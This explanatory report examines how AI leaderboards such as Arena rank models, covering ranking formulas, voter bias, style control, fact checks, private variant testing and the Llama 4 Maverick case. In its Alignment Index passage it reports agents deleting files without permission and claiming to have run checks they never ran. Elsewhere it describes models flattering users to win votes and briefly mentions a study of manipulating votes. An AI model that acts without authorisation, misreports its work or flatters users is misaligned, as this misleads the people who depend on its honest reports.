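A different formula can also produce a different order from the same votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the University of Michigan's advice on leaderboards, compares Bradley-Terry, Elo, Glicko and a Markov chain method. The Markov chain method simulates walkers who keep moving from model to model, usually towards the winner of a battle. Glicko resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and gives less weight to results against opponents with uncertain ratings.

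The researchers used Arena votes that were spread unevenly, with between 954 and 30,416 battles per model. Their other dataset, SLAM, had between 501 and 529 battles for each of its 11 models. They first looked for trios in which one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. They also held back a quarter of the votes and scored each method's predictions of them from 0 to 1.

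| Method | Trios in order, Arena | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

No method did best on every test. Bradley-Terry kept the most trios in order, while Elo best predicted the uneven Arena votes. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because its results changed with the value of K and because two runs could rank the same two models differently, even after averaging over 10,000 random orders of the battles. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley-Terry for most others.

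They worried mainly that Bradley-Terry overrated models that won very often, especially new ones with few battles. Buyers should also be wary of new models because a score based on few votes has a wide margin of error. With only the 1,000 votes that Arena requires for a listing, a model would have a margin of about 20 points, roughly twice Gemini 4 Carbon's.

When every model had a similar number of battles, the choice of ranking method made little difference. On SLAM, the Bradley-Terry and Glicko rankings had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.81 on the Arena votes. The choice also made little difference in *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares interactive data dashboards built by eight models. Plain average win rates, Bradley-Terry and a related formula all gave the same order. Giving every topic equal weight swapped two mid-ranked models whose confidence intervals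 already overlapped.

Anyone with the votes can repeat this check by fitting a second ranking method to them. If two models change places, the votes don't separate them clearly enough to justify choosing between them by rank.

### False and careless votes

All these checks assume that people voted honestly and paid attention. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes an offline simulation in which false votes could raise or lower a chosen model's rank if Arena had no defences. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on countermeasures. The simulation shows that an arena needs such defences, but it is not evidence that anyone has distorted the current ranking.

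Careless votes are probably more common, since Arena's visitors come for free access to the models and have little reason to vote carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) used about 55,000 Arena votes to test how such votes affect the rankings. According to Huang and colleagues, it found that replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

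Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a model would win 60% of its battles with a rival when every vote is careful, and one vote in ten is instead random, it will win 59% on average, and its rating lead will shrink from 70 points to 63. Careless voting spread evenly across models therefore narrows the gaps without favouring any model. It changes the order mainly where models were already close.

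Careless voting is also hard to detect. The choice between two good answers may be only a matter of taste, so an attentive vote looks just like a careless one. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* suggests checking whether each user's votes, taken together, produce a ranking similar to other users', instead of examining single votes.

Arena has added several filters of its own. In July 2025 it strengthened its limit on repeated prompts. It now keeps only some of the votes on prompts in the top 0.5% by frequency, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to identify the model, for example by asking its name, which make up less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

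In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently and reported only minimal changes in rank. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the order hadn't depended much on the newly removed votes.

New ways of collecting votes can bring new biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

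A model's score can therefore change because Arena changed its rules. Voters' standards also rise over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Both are good reasons to compare two models on the same day's leaderboard, and to read the changelog before treating a drop in score as a decline in quality.

### When to treat two models as tied

For most choices, it is enough to count two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap or their scores are less than 20 points apart. The 20-point limit is a judgement with some support. A 20-point lead means only about 53 wins in 100, and when Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2025 votes for how similar the models' answers were, some scores moved by as much as 21 points. For two versions or sizes of the same model, direct votes are a better guide than the scores.

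Under this rule, Gemini 4 Carbon, with 1,526 points on the mid-November board, ties with Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus was 19 points behind Carbon and their intervals didn't overlap, so they tie only because the gap is within the 20-point limit. Claude Fable 5 was 22 points behind Carbon with no overlap, so it counts as lower than Carbon, although it ties with Opus. Since two models that tie with a third don't necessarily tie with each other, a buyer should compare each candidate directly with the highest-scoring model they could use. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 were about six points apart that month, so anyone choosing between them should base the choice on licence, memory and results on their own prompts.

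## Checking what the voters rewarded

A clear gap in Arena score shows that voters preferred one model's answers, but not whether they did so because the answers were accurate, well laid out or pleasant to read. To look for the reasons, researchers have compared votes with expert opinion, the form of the answers and checked facts.

### The crowd and the experts

The case for arenas is that real users bring their own prompts and vote without knowing which model wrote which answer. The prompts are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic, they found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts.

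"Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" also checked the votes against expert judgement. Berkeley graduate students rejudged a sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of battles, and with each other in 79% to 90%.

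These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. Voters preferred it to Llama-2-13b 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked it that often, but otherwise at random, would still agree in about 75% of battles:

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75

The same sum for the other comparisons gives the chance figures in this table.

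| Who is compared | Llama-2-13b battles | By chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The chance figures are based on every vote picking one of the two models, and would be lower if some votes were ties. Assuming no ties, voters agreed with the first expert about the Llama battles no more often than they would by chance. In the other three comparisons, agreement was 5 to 12 points above chance.

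The voters ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than the experts did. Their votes put it about 250 points ahead of Llama-2-13b on the chess scale, while the two experts' votes put it 330 to 370 points ahead. According to Chiang and colleagues, the experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts that had no right answer. Voters agreed with the experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and the researchers attribute most of that difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A buyer who needs accuracy should therefore expect an arena to understate some of the gaps between models that careful checking would reveal.

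### Who votes and what they ask

In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each made up less than 2%. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying the latest models. They also warned that prompts typed into a chat website may differ from those a business would send, and that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

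A small group of visitors also casts a large share of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* distinguished voters by network address and counted about 492,000 of them up to August 2024. They cast fewer than four votes each on average, but the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions never changed.

An arena's results depend on who votes, because the gap between two models varies with what people ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. If a site's visitors asked about these two topics equally often, GPT-4's overall win rate would be 75%, which is too low for programmers and too high for film fans.

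Arena's recent votes have moved further towards technical work. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats into battles, which it says bring longer, harder prompts and more coding. Specialised questions are still rare. When Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified. A buyer with a specialised use should look at that ranking, or at the ones for fields such as law and medicine that Arena launched the same day. These rankings have wider margins of error because they use fewer votes.

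The French arena compar:IA has a very different, mostly French-speaking public. Natural science and technology make up 18% of topics and education another 14%, which Termignon and colleagues suggest may reflect heavy use in schools and universities. A national programme for digital skills has added the site to its AI course and expects more than 1.5 million students to use it there in 2026. A pupil asking how photosynthesis works may want a shorter, simpler answer than a programmer on Arena would.

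compar:IA also collects its data differently. Visitors can react to single messages as well as vote on the whole conversation, and its Bradley-Terry ranking uses both. The site asks for no account, which encourages people to take part but leaves its makers with little information about who they are. Termignon and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on which people choose to visit and what they ask. For a French school choosing a tutor model, that public may be close to the right one. For a French law firm, a ranking from French pupils may be no better a guide than one from English-speaking programmers.

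### Voters who want different things

Language may change which model people prefer. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, split about 89,000 decisive Arena votes and 19,000 ties by language and task, and fitted a separate ranking to each group. The overall top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. One of them, Grok 4, came last of 52 models among voters writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

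These shifts are probably exaggerated. Moondra and colleagues ranked the models for any group with at least 50 votes, but with 50 votes and 52 models, each model appears in only about two battles. A model that wins both by chance will score far too high. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes small groups look more consistent than they are.

Their main result has a similar weakness. They said that a ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner a high enough chance of winning, and found that five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, against 21% for the overall ranking. But any ranking with very wide gaps between models, paired with the same ranking upside down, would cover every vote. Language plausibly still matters, since models learn from very unequal amounts of text in different languages. Termignon and colleagues point out that French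 made up only 0.16% of the training text for Llama 2. A buyer whose users write in Arabic should treat the overall ranking as weak evidence and test candidates in Arabic.

A single score can mislead even when every group is large and every vote is careful. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, A to F. In one population, 60% of users rank them from A down to F and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a second population, opinions are more mixed, but each model still beats every later one by 60 to 40. Because the results for each pair are the same in both populations, the Bradley-Terry method ranks the models from A to F in both.

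Suppose a company tries the top three models and lets each employee keep a favourite. In the first population, 40% of employees can choose only from the three models they like least. In the second, everyone's favourite is among the three. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which population their company has.

Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a test. A shortlist of k models fails if more than 1/k of users prefer the same omitted model to every model on the list. For a shortlist of three, the limit is a third of users. The first population's shortlist of A, B and C fails because 40% of users prefer F to all three.

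They then applied the test to simulated users based on Arena's published votes. They used 20 leading models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and gave each simulated user preferences close to one category's ranking. When users within a category largely agreed, Arena's method failed for shortlists of four and five models. When their preferences varied more, it failed only for five, and when they varied a great deal, it never failed. Real voters may not divide neatly by category, so the simulation shows that the problem could arise on Arena, but not how many people it affects.

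The researchers also designed a ranking method that passed in every case, but it has to choose each voter's next battle based on their earlier votes, so it can't be applied to votes that Arena has already collected. A buyer can get part of the benefit by taking one candidate from each of the categories that matter to different groups of users, instead of the top few from the overall ranking.

### Style control

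Voters might also prefer an answer for its form, since headings and bullet points make it look thorough before anyone has read it. In 2024, *Does style matter?*, from LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a correction for this called style control.

It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, one each for length, headers, bold text and lists:

log-odds of a win = s_i − s_j + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

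Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature. For length, it starts as the difference divided by the total:

(length of i − length of j) / (length of i + length of j)

An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second. LMSYS then rescaled the four features to make their effects comparable.

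Each γ is the effect of that feature on votes, and the fit estimates all four together with the models' scores. It can separate the features' effects from the scores because each model's answers vary in these features. If Alder usually beats Birch when its answer is longer and usually loses when it is shorter, the fit attributes Alder's wins more to length and less to Alder itself.

The last column of this table gives the effects on the chess scale, assuming the rescaling made one unit equal to one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between two answers.

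| Feature | γ | Points for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 |

Length matters far more than the rest. If two models are otherwise equal, the one whose answers are typically longer by one standard deviation would lead by 43 points, which means 56 wins in 100. Alder led Birch by about 55 points in the earlier example. If Alder's answers were longer by that amount, length would account for 43 of those points and leave a lead of 12, or about 52 wins in 100.

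The correction moved some models a long way. LMSYS published ranks for all prompts and for a harder subset.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th, unchanged | 4th to 3rd |

Of these five, only the two small models, Grok-2-mini and GPT-4o-mini, fell. Before the correction, they were tied for sixth with Llama 3.1 405B in the ranking for all prompts. Afterwards, the open-weight Llama model was five places above one of them and twelve above the other.

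### Whether style is part of quality

A clear layout can make an answer better, as a numbered list does for a recipe, and an answer may be longer because it contains something useful. In those cases, removing the effect of style also removes some real quality.

The measured effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS corrected for layout but not length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher figure mostly reflected the effect of length. In the same way, the effect measured for length may include the effects of accuracy or completeness, which the formula also leaves out. LMSYS acknowledged this, giving the example of an answer that is longer and better because it sets out its reasoning step by step. It said randomised trials would be needed to measure the effect of style properly.

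Votes on longer pieces of work show the same difficulty. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who had each asked two models to analyse their data. Analyses that took longer to run and contained more figures and tables won more often, even after the researchers allowed for which models were competing. Voters most often said they preferred an analysis because it was more complete. A report with eight charts may be more complete than one with three, or it may just look that way, and we can't tell which by counting charts.

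In July 2026, Arena defended voters' taste for good presentation, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". Its main concern is that a stylish answer can hide errors. Arena also doesn't treat style the same way in every ranking. In August 2025, it went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores for ranking models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

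Which ranking to use depends on how the answers will be used. A company building a chat assistant can reasonably count presentation as part of the product. A clinic that feeds drug doses straight into a database gains nothing from bold headings and should use the style-controlled scores. If a candidate ranks much lower with style control than without it, the buyer should read a few dozen of its answers and decide whether the extra length is useful.

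Arena uses the same technique to adjust for the two biases in its converted chats. One term covers the left-hand position, and the other covers models from the same company as the earlier answers. Such a model may continue the conversation in a way users find familiar. Without the second term, a company with many chat users would rise in the ranking simply because more of these battles followed its own models' answers. That would probably hurt the less familiar open models most.

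These conversions also didn't let users vote without picking a winner, as ordinary battles do. Arena discards a conversion if the user skips the vote, so each one it counts has a winner, even if the user thought both answers were poor.

### Errors that voters miss

Style control can't detect a false statement, so Arena began checking facts directly. In July 2026 it reported on about 130,000 ordinary battles and 40,000 with web search. Software split each answer into claims and kept those that could be checked online. Search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and the answer with the higher average won the "factuality battle". A win counted more when the gap between the averages was wider.

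In ordinary battles, answers contained about five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, which means roughly two false claims for every three answers. With web search, 89% of claims were true, but answers contained nearly ten of them, so the average answer had about one false claim. Search therefore made each claim slightly more reliable but did not reduce the number of errors in a typical answer, although the search models also received different questions.

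Models that did well in votes were only slightly more likely to score well on factual accuracy, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal". A long answer full of facts can impress voters even if it includes several mistakes, and a model that avoids mistakes by declining to give any information loses the vote.

Arena now lets readers combine the votes and the factuality battles into one score per model. The battles count for 25% of the weight by default, though readers can change this. In a factuality battle, an answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. A model still can't reach the top just by avoiding checkable claims, because the votes have most of the weight.

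Most open models lost points as the weight on facts increased, except for Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3. Someone who compares an open model with a closed one on votes alone may therefore underestimate how much accuracy they would give up. The combined ranking isn't the default, so users have to switch it on.

The check scores an answer by the share of its claims that are correct, so an answer with one error in ten claims beats an answer with one error in five, although both contain one error. It also counts a wrong publication date the same as a wrong dose. Law and government was the least accurate field, so a lawyer shouldn't rely on a model's overall figure. A clinic needs to check answers to its own questions and count the errors that could harm its patients.

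Style control and the fact check can both miss flattery. Suppose a visitor who plans to open a third café asks two models for feedback. One praises the plan and the other points out that the first two cafés are losing money. The visitor may well vote for the praise. If the answers are equally long and formatted the same way, style control changes nothing. The fact check skips opinions, such as Arena's own example, the claim that the current president is doing a good job.

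A model that agrees with its users could therefore gain votes without either correction revealing it. A buyer can easily test for this by asking a model the same question twice, once as a user who favours an idea and once as a user who opposes it. If the model sides with the user both times, its agreement is not evidence for or against the idea. Fifty such pairs would show whether one candidate does this far more often than another.

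### The better of two bad answers

A vote between two answers also doesn't show whether either was good enough. Alder would rank above Birch whether voters rejected both models' answers in 5% of battles or 50%. The "both are bad" button records such rejections, but voters now press it more readily than they used to.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* measured this with 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers kept only battles between models with fixed versions, such as open-weight models and dated releases from OpenAI. They then followed the votes for each pair over time. Since the models hadn't changed, any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

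Within the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise. After the researchers adjusted for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts, it was still 1.57 points a month, and on easy English questions it was 1.30. It also continued between changes to the website. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The most likely explanation is that people had got used to better models elsewhere.

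In 2024, voters could still tell which answer was better, but they became less willing to accept it. The stronger model in a pair won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no upward or downward trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen in the months after May 2023, when the data begin, but those months had few votes and few models.

Voters therefore did not reject both answers less often as models across the site improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet the share of battles in which voters rejected both answers went from 19.4% at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end.

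In a trial, people should mark whether each answer is good enough to use as well as which one they prefer, because neither a rank nor a rejection rate from two years ago can show a buyer that a model's answers are acceptable. If the trial is repeated a year later, it should include one of the original open-weight models, run with the same settings, to show whether people's standards have changed. When the researchers used other fixed models in this way to measure the change in voters' standards, and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

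### Scoring what agents do

Votes are even harder to interpret when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The user sees the finished report and may never look at the files the agent changed. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking, Agent Arena, that relies on behaviour instead of votes between two answers. Its signals include whether users download the files the agent makes, whether they express disapproval, and how often they ask the agent to try again.

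The method, which Arena calls causal tracing, treats an agent as a system of several components, including the language model. The data come from millions of interactions in which people used agents for work such as software engineering and financial analysis.

Behavioural signals can also mislead, and Arena has already had to redefine two of them. Its measure of steerability recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes therefore earned no credit, even though one that made ten and fixed nine would have done well. Since 30 September 2026 the measure has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so models also get credit for getting things right the first time.

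The other signal measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command. It ignored sessions without failures, and its rules sometimes counted an empty search result as an error. In October, Arena replaced it with the rate of failures per command, as judged by a language model, and many models changed rank. A buyer relying on the old signal might have chosen an agent that recovered quickly but failed often.

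The Alignment Index, which Arena launched on 8 October 2026, measures conduct that users would object to if they knew about it. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists three signals: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and found that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. A voter who sees only the final report cannot detect either problem, so anyone choosing an open model to work on real files should also read the logs of what it did.

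## Checking how each model was entered and which version was tested

A company may try dozens of versions of a model in private before choosing one to publish on a leaderboard, and the version that earned the score may differ from the one people can download. Anyone choosing an open model needs to check both how it was entered and which version was tested. The version matters especially for open models because many firms besides the maker may compress a model and host it under the same name.

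### Private tests on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own open-weight models on Arena. They began the audit after one of those models seemed to appear in fewer battles than closed rivals, and they disclosed this interest.

Arena didn't list private tests, so the researchers ran a script that started about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025, with prompts about the models' identity. Responses from models with code names such as "kronus" and "polus" identified them as Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic labs.

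These counts are estimates, because models can be wrong about who made them and the team couldn't identify 14 others. Meta was also about to release Llama 4, so it probably had more to test than usual. But nobody disputes that private testing happened. LMArena defended the practice in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and argued that any model maker could use it.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

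Suppose a company enters the same model under ten code names. The ten copies are equally good, but different people vote on them, so some get higher scores by luck. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be above the model's true one. The average gain is

expected gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)] × σ

σ is the standard error of a single score, the typical size of its random error. Each Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first factor is the average value of the highest of N draws. The last column of the table assumes a standard error of 5 points.

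| Copies tested | Average highest draw | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this formula to 4,676 Arena battles. The median model had 163 votes, and at that number, publishing the best of 27 scores would add 45 points. At 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, Messing projected a gain of 10 points. LMArena reported a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The last two gains both imply a standard error of about 5 points, so the size of the gain from luck is fairly well established.

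Buyers can estimate this gain from the leaderboard. The margin beside a score is 1.96 standard errors, so choosing the best of 27 equally good variants raises the score by about that margin. In mid-November 2026, ten more points would have moved Claude Fable 5 from fifth place to third, though they amount to only about one more win in 100.

Singh and colleagues' own simulation gave much larger gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's team objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation in scores the researchers had assumed. The formula supports this objection. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, a company would need scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than five times the random error at 3,000 votes, so most of the variation would have to come from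 real differences between the variants.

Arena's team sees nothing wrong with such gains, because it thinks benchmarks should help companies find their best models. But a company that picks from 27 versions by Arena score gets the one that Arena's voters like most, which might not be the one that is most accurate at extracting drug doses.

### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap was within the expected noise because the confidence intervals overlapped.

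Both sides are right about this test. The copies were identical, so the gap between their scores had to be noise, but a company that published only the higher score, 1,069, would still benefit from it. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so publishing only the higher of two such scores would add about 6 points on average.

The researchers then entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. The intervals overlap slightly here too, but the 38-point gap has a margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably preferred one version. A company that can test both versions before release can learn which one to publish, which gives it an advantage over a lab that enters only one.

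### Hidden variants on fixed benchmarks

Companies can also run a fixed benchmark on every version of a model they have and choose the best score. The gain from luck is usually smaller there, because all the versions answer the same questions and similar versions tend to get the same ones wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that choosing the best of 27 related variants requires the same correction for luck as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

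Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many it could have tried before a published lead stopped being convincing. They applied the calculation to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on Hugging Face by fixed tests. On the leaderboard's first version, the top model's lead passed an ordinary statistical test. If the scores of any two hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead would remain convincing with up to eight variants, but not with 27. One lead on the second version was wide enough to remain convincing with 27.

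Few other leads were large enough for hidden variants to matter. Yang and Chen checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the first version, and only three passed the ordinary test before any correction for those variants. A buyer comparing neighbouring models on such a leaderboard can usually treat them as tied without knowing how many versions anyone tested.

### Who gets the battles and the data

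Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Luck inflates these figures too, because each is the highest of many daily rates, but it can't explain a tenfold difference. LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

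Extra battles give a model's maker more data, but they don't raise the model's score by themselves, because Arena reweights the votes. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. Under the policy at the time, the maker of a model that someone else hosted could ask for only 20% of the data from its battles. Private variants also bring in data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

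The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data open models received. Singh and colleagues estimated that closed models received 61.4%, open-weight models 29.7%, and fully open-source models, a narrower group, 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models had actually received 40.9% and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. But the researchers' two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

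To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples from Arena. An LLM judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
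|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. LMArena objected that the result didn't apply to the live leaderboard because no people had voted in the test. The lack of human votes is a good reason not to expect a gain of the same size on Arena, but some gain is still likely because the ArenaHard prompts came from Arena's visitors, who keep asking similar things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

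A buyer can't see how much Arena data a company trained on. But if an open model ranks high on Arena and only average on tests with right answers, training on Arena data is one possible reason.

### Retired models

Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of closed ones.

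A retired model's score comes from its old battles, so it reflects what people were asking at the time. In early 2025 about 44% of prompts were in languages other than English, up from 24% in April 2023. A model that was unusually good at Russian but was retired in 2023 would have had little chance to benefit from that skill.

In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model before the mix of tasks changed produced a different final ranking from keeping all four. The researchers chose drastic changes, such as a drop from 90% to 20% in one model's chance of beating another, so real effects are probably smaller. Even so, a buyer comparing a new open model with a much older one should check whether the older model still appears in battles.

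### Whether Arena favoured large companies

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena answered that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that every company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues said Cohere had entered its private variants to measure the benefit of testing and had never entered any before.

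The published policy disclosed private testing, but that doesn't mean every lab knew it could enter many variants at once. Academic labs may have tested no variants privately because nobody told them they could, or because they had fewer models to test. The available evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) thought Arena's first replies had missed the main point, which was that companies could still choose their highest-scoring variant and hide the other scores. He wanted a note beside each leading model listing the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores, so that readers could tell whether the company had one lucky version or several strong ones.

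### Arena's rules since April 2026

The company changed some of its rules within weeks. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that May, if a maker had tested more than ten models at once before release, the released model's score was provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the April 2026 policy, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the score as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes, regardless of how many variants it tested.

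Fresh votes help because the luck that led a company to choose one variant doesn't carry over to new voters. Suppose luck has raised a variant's score by ten points over its first 3,000 votes. If Arena combines those votes with 2,000 fresh ones, about six of those points remain, and with 20,000 fresh ones, only about one remains. If Arena drops the old votes, the extra points disappear at once. The policy doesn't specify which method Arena uses or how many fresh votes are enough, so buyers should be cautious about a small lead in a preliminary score.

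Under Arena's 2026 policy, companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Arena doesn't require them to reveal how many they tried. The policy doesn't include Singh and colleagues' recommendations to limit the number of variants, such as to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. It also omits Yang and Chen's suggestions that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they had and request a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results.

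Other parts of the policy do answer the critics. Arena now publicly lists retired models. Once it starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. But outsiders may have less data for checking those scores. In May 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, but under its current policy it promises only a fraction of the data.

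### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Even a score unaffected by luck is useless for choosing a model if it belongs to a different one. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, cited an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

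People could download Maverick, but not the version that earned the score. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* reported that Meta's fine print described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality". Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use that version.

Three days after the launch, LMArena said in a statement, which Willison also reproduced, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal.

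Ten points of luck probably can't explain a fall of 30 places, so most of it must have come from differences between the two versions. A buyer couldn't have spotted the problem from style control either, because that correction moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. The one reliable warning was the entry's full name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which didn't match the name on the download page.

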